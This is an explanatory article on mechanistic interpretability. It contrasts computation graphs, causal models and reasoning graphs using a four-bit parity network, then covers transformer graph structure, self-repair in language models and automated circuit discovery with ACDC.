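# Computation Graphs, Causal Graphs and Reasoning Graphs in Neural Network Interpretability

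## Three graphs drawn for one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. Engineers design the procedure, but it doesn't produce an explanation of the resulting calculation. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

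Researchers often present their findings as a graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by lines, called edges. In a directed graph, every edge is an arrow, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A directed graph is acyclic if following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A family tree with arrows from parents to children is an example.

One can draw at least three directed graphs for a single answer from a language model. The computation graph shows the operations the network runs, with the intermediate values as nodes. A causal model is a simpler set of variables that someone proposes for the network's internals, together with predictions about what happens when one of them changes. The reasoning graph has claims as nodes and arrows from each claim to the claims it supports. The three graphs can look identical, but they can also differ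 even when each is correct about what it represents. One can see how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand.

### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does the same kind of processing with its own parameters. An activation is any value the network computes along the way for a given input.

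A layer has two kinds of component. An attention head carries information between token positions: at each position it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and adds up information from them in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers there by one matrix, puts the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both kinds of component add their output to a running total at each position, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues, leaving out a rescaling step, write this as

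h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the residual stream as layer ℓ receives it, and h′_ℓ is the same total once the attention output has gone in. After the last layer the network converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because one neuron (a unit of an MLP, for example) often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that represent one recognisable property, such as the colour red or words of praise. They commonly find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate features while using only a few at a time. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may have no causal role in the model.

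### Causal models and interventions

Describing something's causal role means describing what would happen if it were different, and a causal model does this exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a pair (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. F gives each variable a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. An input has no parents, so its function is a constant. Running the model means starting with the values of the inputs and computing the rest by following the arrows from parent to child. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B in some setting of the other variables, though not every change to A has to.

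An intervention, usually written do(Z = z), replaces the function that computes Z with the constant z. This cuts all the arrows into Z, and everything downstream is then recomputed. Setting a value is different from observing it. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm.

A network's forward pass already fits this definition. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input data are the outside conditions, the activations and outputs are the variables, and an experimenter can overwrite any activation and let the rest of the network run. This makes networks far easier to experiment on than brains. But a person can learn very little from a causal model with one variable for every activation of a large network, so researchers look for a smaller model that makes the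 same predictions.

The literature uses these terms loosely. The glossary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a single entry for "causal/computation graph" and reserves "interpretation" for the much smaller causal graph that explains it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls the smaller graph an "algorithm". *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses "a causal graph of the computation" for a different graph, which shows strong contributions between features in a modified copy of the network. It is safer to keep "causal model" for the smaller graph, since somebody proposes it and it could turn out to be wrong.

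### Four bits and their parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For two bits this is the XOR operation, which returns 1 when they differ. Take a network that computes the parity of four bits, x1 to x4. Its hidden layer holds only two values, p = x1 XOR x2 and q = x3 XOR x4, and its output is p XOR q. The computation graph is a tree:

```
x1 ──┐
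     ├──> p ──┐
x2 ──┘        │
              ├──> output
x3 ──┐        │
     ├──> q ──┘
x4 ──┘
```

On the input 1011 the network computes p = 1 and q = 0, and the output is 1.

Now suppose that a system built around this network has to explain its answer. It might go through the bits from left to right and write down the parity so far: 1, 1, 0, 1. As a reasoning graph, that explanation is a chain, with each bit entering in turn:

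```
bit 1 is 1 ──┐
             ├──> first two: parity 1 ──┐
bit 2 is 0 ──┘                          ├──> first three: parity 0 ──┐
bit 3 is 1 ─────────────────────────────┘                            ├──> all four: parity 1
bit 4 is 1 ──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Every step and the conclusion are correct, but the network never runs this chain. The first written number is x1, the second always equals p, and the last is the output. Only the third, the parity of the first three bits, matches no value in the network. The inputs 0010 and 0001 produce the same hidden state (p = 0, q = 1), but their first three bits have parity 1 and 0 respectively.

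On 1011, the mismatch is easy to miss because q happens to be 0, so the last three written numbers, 1, 0, 1, are the same as p, q and the output. On 1010, the written steps end in 1, 0, 0, while p, q and the output are 1, 1, 0.

The two shapes also give two candidate causal models of the network. The tree model has the same drawing as the computation graph. The chain model has variables r2 and r3 for the running parities:

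```
x1 ──┐
     ├──> r2 ──┐
x2 ──┘         ├──> r3 ──┐
x3 ────────────┘         ├──> output
x4 ──────────────────────┘
```

XOR gives the same result however one groups the bits, so ((x1 XOR x2) XOR x3) XOR x4 equals (x1 XOR x2) XOR (x3 XOR x4) on all sixteen inputs. Both are valid derivations of the answer, so the explanation will pass a line-by-line check whichever one the network ran. Checking every output can't identify the derivation either, because both causal models predict all the outputs correctly.

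### When an arrow is false

An arrow in the computation graph means that an operation takes a particular value as input. An arrow from x3 to p would be false, because the operation that produces p doesn't take x3. This can be checked by reading the program, without an experiment. The graph is the same for all sixteen inputs, and only the values at the nodes change. A true arrow can still make no difference on a given input, for instance if its weight is zero.

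An arrow in a causal model is false if the network doesn't respond as the arrow implies. In the tree, x4 affects the output only through q, so changing x4 while holding q fixed should not change the output, and in this network it doesn't. The chain has x4 acting directly on the output alongside r3, so it requires an internal state corresponding to r3, which this network lacks. An experimenter can test such claims by swapping internal values between two inputs. The arrows are the same for every input, but a causal model holds only for the inputs it covers. If somebody tested the network only on inputs where x3 equals x4, q would always be 0, and an even smaller model, "the output is p", would pass every test.

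The tree looks like a copy of the computation graph here because the example treats XOR as one operation, but real networks have to build XOR from simpler parts. Geiger and colleagues use a similar tree made of XNOR gates, which return 1 when their two inputs agree, so the circuit returns the opposite of parity. They implement it in a small network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), together represent the first gate, whose value is 1 exactly when the two units are equal. The network has thirteen variables and the causal model has seven, and one row of four hidden units has no counterpart in the model.

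How one splits a system into variables also matters. Geiger and colleagues rewrite the same circuit so that one inner variable holds the first gate's value and the other already holds the final answer. No node now holds the second gate's value, but one can recover it by comparing the two inner variables. Whether the rewritten circuit still runs the tree depends on which recodings one allows, and their definition of "implementing" a computation is explicitly relative to that choice.

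More than one causal model can survive testing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every subset of neurons. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each at several different places. The four-bit network avoids this problem with the tree and the chain only because its hidden layer contains so little, and a larger network leaves more room for rival models to fit.

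Unlike an arrow in the other two graphs, an arrow in a reasoning graph is false when the premises don't support the conclusion. "The first two bits have parity 1 and the third bit is 1, so the first three have parity 1" is a bad step whatever network produced it. This graph changes with the input because its nodes are claims about particular bits. On the input 1010, several of those claims would be different.

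The written steps need not form a chain, either. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) have a one-layer transformer write out parities of two values at a time, arranged as a binary tree. For four bits, the three written steps can be exactly p, q and the output. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) instead treats parity as a machine with two states, even and odd, and its state is again the running parity. Kim and Suzuki's transformer takes each written parity back in as input for the next step, so the writing is part of the computation, whereas the explanation in the toy system above comes after the answer and plays no part in producing it.

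### Trees and chains in trained transformers

Similar alternatives arise in trained transformers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow three or five objects through up to a hundred reshufflings and report the final order. Like parity, this problem allows any grouping of the steps. A model could simulate one reshuffling per layer, which would take about a hundred layers for a hundred reshufflings. Or it could combine neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that after ℓ layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^ℓ reshufflings. Seven layers are then enough for a hundred reshufflings, because 2^7 is 128.

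The share of correct intermediate orders readable from the activations should grow linearly with depth if the network uses step-by-step simulation, and roughly double at each layer if it uses pairwise grouping. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some of their models also computed a shortcut first, whether the number of two-object swaps so far was even or odd, and others did not. Two models could differ in this way even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data.

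They say these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each strategy. The chain's necessary signs were missing, so the result is fairly strong evidence against the chain in these models, but only moderate evidence for the tree. The result also comes from small models on an artificial task, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar finding in language. When a text changes the contents of a box several times, it reports that models don't work through the changes in order from layer to layer. A person describing either task would naturally go one step at a time, and a model that wrote out its reasoning might well do the same.

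### The graph of the world

People confuse these three graphs with a fourth, the causal graph of the system that the inputs describe. Suppose the four bits are the positions of four switches that control one hallway lamp, so that flipping any of them turns the lamp on or off. Electricians wire such switches in a row, with two wires between each switch and the next. The first switch puts the current on one of the two wires, and each middle switch either passes it straight on or crosses it over. The live wire at each stage gives the running parity of the switches so far. The causal graph of the hallway is therefore a chain, while the network that predicts the lamp combines the bits in a tree. The sequence "1, 1, 0, 1" would describe the wiring accurately but would be wrong about the network.

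McGrath and colleagues equate the compute graph with the causal graph, but they say they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes.

A network can still hold some representation of the world in its activations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "world model" when one can recover a relevant property of the world from the network's internals and those internals causally contribute to its predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) discusses an older example, a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a review. When researchers set the neuron's value by hand, the sentiment of the network's generated text changed accordingly.

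The world a network represents can also be a graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes an experiment with prompts made up of moves around either a grid or a ring. Copying late activations from one prompt into another shifted the model's predictions towards neighbours in the first prompt's graph. In the last layers, this held even for connections that the receiving prompt had never shown, which suggests that the activations carried more than a list of recent moves. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to ring prompts recovered about 45% of the full difference, while random directions had almost no effect. The grid's nodes are items in the prompt, not attention heads or MLPs, and its edges are moves between those items.

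The other three graphs, as they apply to the parity network, compare as follows.

| | Computation graph | Causal model | Reasoning graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Values the network computes | Variables proposed for its internals | Claims |
| An edge means | This operation takes that value as input | Changing this variable can change that one | This claim helps support that one |
| An edge is false if | The operation doesn't take the value | The network doesn't respond to interventions as predicted | The premises don't support the conclusion |
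| Varies with the input? | No, only the values do | No, within the inputs it covers | Yes, the claims concern particular bits |
| Shape for the parity network | Tree | Tree (the chain is a rival that fails) | Chain, in the explanation given |

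## The computation graph of a transformer

The parity network's computation graph fits on a few lines. A transformer has a graph of the same kind, and one can read every arrow off the equations of the forward pass. Let h_{ℓ,t} be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and let h_{0,t} be the numbers that stand for the token itself. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write out the pass for GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Split up by token position, and again without the rescaling steps, the earlier formula for one layer becomes

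a_{ℓ,t} = Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1,1}, …, h_{ℓ−1,t})

m_{ℓ,t} = MLP_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1,t} + a_{ℓ,t})

h_{ℓ,t} = h_{ℓ−1,t} + a_{ℓ,t} + m_{ℓ,t}

To get the graph, make every quantity a node and draw an arrow to it from each quantity on the right-hand side of its equation. With one layer and two tokens, there are eight nodes and thirteen arrows:

| Node | Its parents |
|---|---|
| a_{1,1} | h_{0,1} |
| a_{1,2} | h_{0,1}, h_{0,2} |
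| m_{1,1} | h_{0,1}, a_{1,1} |
| m_{1,2} | h_{0,2}, a_{1,2} |
| h_{1,1} | h_{0,1}, a_{1,1}, m_{1,1} |
| h_{1,2} | h_{0,2}, a_{1,2}, m_{1,2} |

Only attention connects the two positions, always from the first token to the second. No arrow runs from a later layer to an earlier one, so the graph is acyclic.

The graph differs slightly in other transformers. Variengien and Winsor note that in the Pythia models, the MLP takes only h_{ℓ−1,t} as input, so there is no arrow from a_{ℓ,t} to m_{ℓ,t}. It is easy to get such an arrow wrong on paper. McGrath and colleagues write their model's equations in the Pythia form, but when they measure effects, they count each layer's MLP as downstream of the same layer's attention. Only one of these can be right for a given network, and checking its code would show which.

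### Counting the arrows

The third equation is a running sum, so the stream after layer ℓ is the token's initial numbers plus the output of every attention head and MLP up to that point. The input to a component in layer 12 is therefore a sum that includes the outputs of all the components in layers 1 to 11. If we leave out the stream and draw arrows directly between components, almost every earlier component has an arrow to every later one.

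GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP. With one node for each head and MLP, one for the input and one for the output, the graph has 158 nodes, as in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025). Researchers usually draw three arrows into a head from each earlier component, one each for the query, key and value that the head computes from its input. The query and key together determine how much weight each position gets, and the value is the information the head carries across. A head in layer ℓ has 1 + 13(ℓ−1) earlier nodes, so the heads receive 31,320 arrows in total. The MLPs receive another 1,014 and the output 157. This makes 32,491 arrows, the same figure that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives for this model.

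Of the 12,403 possible pairs of nodes, 11,611 have at least one arrow between them. The other 792 are all pairs of heads in the same layer.

This graph gives each component a single node for all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a separate node at each position, so the graph grows with the length of the prompt. For sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the paper reports about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

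### What stays fixed when the input changes

As in the parity network, only the values at the nodes change with the input, provided that the prompt length stays the same.

Attention weights change with the input, but they are activations, so they belong at nodes of the computation graph, not on its edges. A head might put most of its weight on "Mary" in one sentence and on the full stop in another, and researchers often draw these weights as lines between words. The weight that position t gives to position s is computed by multiplying the query at t by the key at s, then rescaling so that the weights add up to one. The operation takes in the values from all permitted positions, including those with a weight near zero, so the edges stay the same when the weights change.

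A fixed graph is harder to define for a mixture-of-experts model, where a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. One option is to include every expert in the graph and multiply the outputs of the unpicked ones by zero. In practice, the computer skips the unpicked experts to save work, so a graph of only the operations it runs would change from token to token. Both graphs are accurate, but the fixed one is more useful for experiments because it also covers what would happen if someone overrode the router.

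Generating text usually involves chance. A forward pass ends with a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is deterministic if the system always picks the most probable token, but usually it draws at random. The graph can represent the draw with an extra node for a random number. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "tea", 0.3 for "coffee" and 0.1 for "water". The system draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "tea" below 0.6, "coffee" from 0.6 to 0.9, and "water" above that. The token is then a deterministic function of two parents, the probabilities and the random number. McGrath and colleagues propose treating noise in other networks the same way, as an additional outside input.

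Each new token adds a column of nodes to the graph. Generation stops when the system draws a token that marks the end, so the draws also affect the number of columns, and the graph is fixed only once the answer is finished. Small internal changes can also have large effects. A random number of 0.7 gives "coffee", but if an intervention raises the probability of "tea" to 0.75, the same number gives "tea", and every later forward pass has a different input. Written reasoning also affects the final answer through the tokens that later passes take as input.

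### The same function drawn differently

Researchers have to choose what counts as a node. McGrath and colleagues use whole attention layers and whole MLPs, though they say that the right unit is unclear and that theirs is probably too coarse. Hanna and colleagues use single attention heads and whole MLPs, and mention neurons as another option. Using neurons would make the graph much larger, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. Features can also be nodes.

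One can also divide up the parameters instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the matrices of attention layers into simpler components and reports that these usually span several heads. If this is the better division, a graph with heads as nodes usually splits a single component among several nodes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) measured how such components affect one another and found a strong link between a component for the name "John" and a component for a repeated name.

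The choice of grain affects which edges rank as most important. Haklay and colleagues estimated the importance of every edge in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. They summed the estimates in two ways, one of which let positive and negative effects at different positions cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made by the same method from different samples of sentences differed by 3.9%.

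The same function can also be computed through different intermediate values. A program that multiplies a number by six could double it and then triple the result, or triple it and then double the result. Both versions give the same output for every input, but the middle value is 2x in the first and 3x in the second. If somebody overwrites the middle value with 10, the first version returns 30 and the second returns 20. The intermediate values in an attention head can vary in the same way. One matrix produces the head's values, and another turns their weighted sum into the head's output. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse can change the values without changing the output.

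The residual stream is another example. The 32,491 arrows come from drawing direct lines between components. If we instead make each state of the stream a node, every component takes its input from one state and adds its output to the next, and GPT-2 small needs only about 600 arrows. No early head then has a direct arrow to a late one, so whether one component influences another "directly" depends partly on how we write the sum. We can also draw a node twice if two later components use it, so that each has its own copy. This doesn't change the output, but it lets an experimenter change what one component receives without affecting the other.

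### Is the computation graph already a causal graph?

McGrath and colleagues equate the two. Laid out step by step, the argument for doing so is:

1. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from its parents.
2. In a forward pass on a prompt of a given length, the tokens come from outside, and every activation is a deterministic function of particular earlier values.
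3. The arrows never form a loop.
4. Overwriting an activation and running the remaining operations is the same as do(Z = z).
5. Therefore the computation graph, together with its functions, is a causal model of the forward pass.

This argument is sound. The second premise still holds with mixture-of-experts routing if we draw every expert, and with sampling if we add the random numbers as outside inputs. McGrath and colleagues point out that the usual difficulties of causal research are almost reversed. The experimenter knows the whole causal model, including every parameter, and can observe every variable at once, but doesn't know what the variables mean.

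However, the causal model in this argument is not unique, because each way of drawing the computation gives a different one. Variengien and Winsor intervene on states of the residual stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also treats the forward pass as a deterministic causal model, but its variables are the strengths of particular directions in the weights. Two drawings can give the same outputs for every input and still give different results under intervention, as the doubling and tripling programs do.

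The functions also matter more than the arrows, since an arrow can be correct even when the influence behind it is negligible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2, counting queries, keys and values separately. Only 1,051 of them, fewer than 4%, passed its statistical test. The computation graph correctly includes an arrow for all 28,512, so the graph alone doesn't show which ones passed.

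A complete and accurate list of edges is therefore a poor explanation. The 25.7 million edges in Llama-3-8B's graph explain why it answered "Mary" only in the sense that running them produces "Mary", and the same list would be the answer to any other question about that forward pass. Explaining the output requires knowing which parts of the graph affect it and by how much, which is difficult to measure.

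### Direct and total effects

Suppose we replace the output of one component and see how far the score of the answer falls. This is the component's total effect, and it includes everything that happens downstream as a result. If Y(u) is the score on prompt u, then changing the component's value from z to z′ has the total effect

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

For the direct effect, we make the same change but hold all the other components at the values M = m(u) that they had on the original run:

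DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Only components at the last token position can directly affect the next token. Components at earlier positions can affect it only through a later attention head.

A component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x equals the input u, here 5. In one version, f is always −x, so the output is 0 and stays at 0 if we set x to zero. In the other, f is 0 as long as x equals u and becomes u otherwise, so the output is 5 and stays at 5. Setting x to zero has a direct effect of −5 and a total effect of zero in both versions, even though x never helps to produce the output in the first and produces all of it in the second until f replaces it.

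### Self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in a seven-billion-parameter model built like Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They used 1,209 prompts to be completed with a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the score of the model's top-ranked next token.

They measured a layer's direct effect by converting its output straight into token scores with the model's final matrix. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on fifteen other prompts and ran the rest of the network. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

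To find out why, they removed one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. In the examples they show, the attention layer at depth 20 contributed much more to the answer after they removed an earlier one, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLPs, by contrast, tended to lower the score of the preferred token in the intact model, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting it was gone.

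Across all the prompts, the compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variation. By that depth, nearly all the response came from the MLPs.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already reported that some heads in GPT-2 small compensate for the loss of others. One suspected cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect.

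Self-repair is consistent with the identity claim, because running the computation graph with one layer overwritten produces exactly the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured. But nobody could have predicted that compensation from the arrows alone. The experiment shows that a small total effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. It doesn't settle whether to attribute an answer to the layer that contributed in the intact model or to the layers that would have compensated if it had been overwritten.

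### Later work on the cause of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

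Self-repair happens partly because the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a few neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution and cancel less when the head is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where two heads that push against the expected name accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the "Mary and John" task. The backup heads on that task used a different mechanism.

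Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this isn't repair at all. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then shifted those neurons gradually from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. A backup that switches on when needed should stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, the contribution of a typical downstream direction followed a straight line,

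E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a full swap, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the shifted neurons. A negative γ means that the direction works against those neurons. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On this account the opposition is present all along, and the ablation merely releases it.

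The straight lines are good evidence for that account on this task, because lines fitted to three settings of λ predicted the response at two others to within about 9% of its range. But this is a single task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights already had a readable link to truth or falsity. In their models, the rescaling of the stream explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This needn't contradict the 30% figure, because swapping in a value from a closely matched statement may not shrink the stream the way a value from unrelated text does.

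Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On the "Mary and John" task, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and removing the three heads that contribute most to this margin changes it by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads along with those three does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if one measures components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure how much more each head matters after removing the main heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

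The proof shows that such a backup is possible, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains one. A score of 0.665 is better than guessing, so the real backups leave some trace in the intact model. This fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues fairly well. On the same task, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

In both accounts, self-repair is more than a general reaction to damage. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar harm, their method no longer found the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in an image model likewise depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

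How much self-repair matters in practice depends on the question. Rushing and Nanda think that partial self-repair is often tolerable for researchers who only want to know whether a component belongs to the part of the graph behind some behaviour, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Borderline components could still be misclassified. For example, removing heads one at a time from the intact model identifies the eight backup heads with a score of only 0.603.

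## Circuits as selected parts of the computation graph

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers select because it accounts for one behaviour on one set of inputs. Most of the arrows in GPT-2 small's graph probably do little for the "Mary and John" task. If a few hundred of them can produce the right name without the rest, researchers can study those instead of the whole network, which is much easier.

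### How the search works

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the procedure that several earlier projects had followed. In slightly finer steps than theirs, it goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that is as similar as possible but lacks whatever produces the behaviour.
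2. Choose a score that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour.
3. Choose the grain of the graph, for example heads and MLPs, or single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position.
4. Ablate nodes or edges, and discard those that barely change the score.
5. Run what is left with everything else ablated, and compare its output with the full model's.

One of their examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with 18 or a higher number. The score is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the others. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year ends in 01, so it doesn't rule out any particular ending.

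For the fourth step, most researchers use activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first two process the original prompt and the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter stores the activations from both. The third repeats one of those runs with a single component's activation copied in from the other. Copying a corrupted value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, although self-repair can hide the damage. Copying an original value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

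Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching, which Conmy and colleagues credit to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, changes only what travels along chosen edges, so an experimenter can test a single edge. For example, if a head feeds both a later head and the output, the experimenter can corrupt what the later head receives without changing the first head's direct contribution to the output.

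### From a manual search to ACDC

The best-known circuit found by manual search is the one for the "Mary and John" task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is called indirect object identification because the model has to name the indirect object, Mary, and not repeat the subject, John. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises two of these classes as the "name-mover heads", which are responsible for the right answer, and the "S-inhibition heads", which suppress the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* evaluated the circuit's faithfulness and whether it left out anything relevant or included anything unnecessary. The results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps.

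Manual searches are slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated the fourth step. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model, H is the subgraph so far, and H∖e is that subgraph without the edge e, then ACDC removes e permanently when

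D_KL(G ‖ H∖e) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ leaves a smaller circuit.

On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the manual circuit at 235 edges, so ACDC seems to have found a correct part of it and missed the rest. For the "Mary and John" circuit, Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph, and Geng and colleagues count 963. The counts probably differ because the original circuit is mainly a list of heads, and turning it into a list of edges takes some judgement.

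ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the correct name less likely, finding them only at very small thresholds. Its results depended on the score, on the corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it examined the edges. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. For the other tasks, they could only compare ACDC's results with the manual circuits, which they warn probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

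### What the circuit is sufficient for

A successful search finds a subgraph that is sufficient for a given score on a distribution of inputs, using one ablation method. Changing the score, the inputs or the ablation method can change the circuit.

In the parity network, two ways of ablating the same node give different circuits on the same inputs. The network's output is p XOR q. Suppose we use only the eight inputs on which x3 and x4 differ, so that q is always 1. If we ablate q by setting it to zero, every answer is wrong, so the search keeps q in the circuit. If we instead replace q with its value on another of the eight inputs, that value is also 1, so every answer stays right and the search discards q.

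This happens in trained models too. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the larger models, circuits that performed well when the missing parts were replaced with corrupted activations fell to near chance when those parts were replaced with zeros.

Running a circuit "alone" can also mean either keeping only the selected edges or, more commonly, keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For one set of edges in the largest Pythia model, the second, looser test gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than the strict one. A reader who sees only the higher number could easily conclude that the selected edges alone produce that accuracy.

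*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem with the choice of inputs. Ordinary text mixes several skills, so if a collection meant to show repetition includes some arithmetic, the circuit may include parts that do arithmetic. Chen and colleagues therefore ran ACDC on each text and on two altered versions that brought out the other influences, and kept only the paths that appeared for the original alone. Removing these paths changed GPT-2 small's answer on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. However, the paths they kept can't reproduce the model's output by themselves, so in this case a subgraph that is sufficient for the output has to contain more than the skill. Chen and colleagues also object that removing one edge or node at a time ignores components that depend on each other.

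### Why a circuit is not yet an explanation

Suppose we replace every XOR in the parity tree with AND, so that the network computes whether all four bits are 1. With all sixteen inputs and a low enough threshold, circuit discovery returns the same seven nodes and six edges for both networks. The drawing doesn't show which operation p computes or what its value represents.

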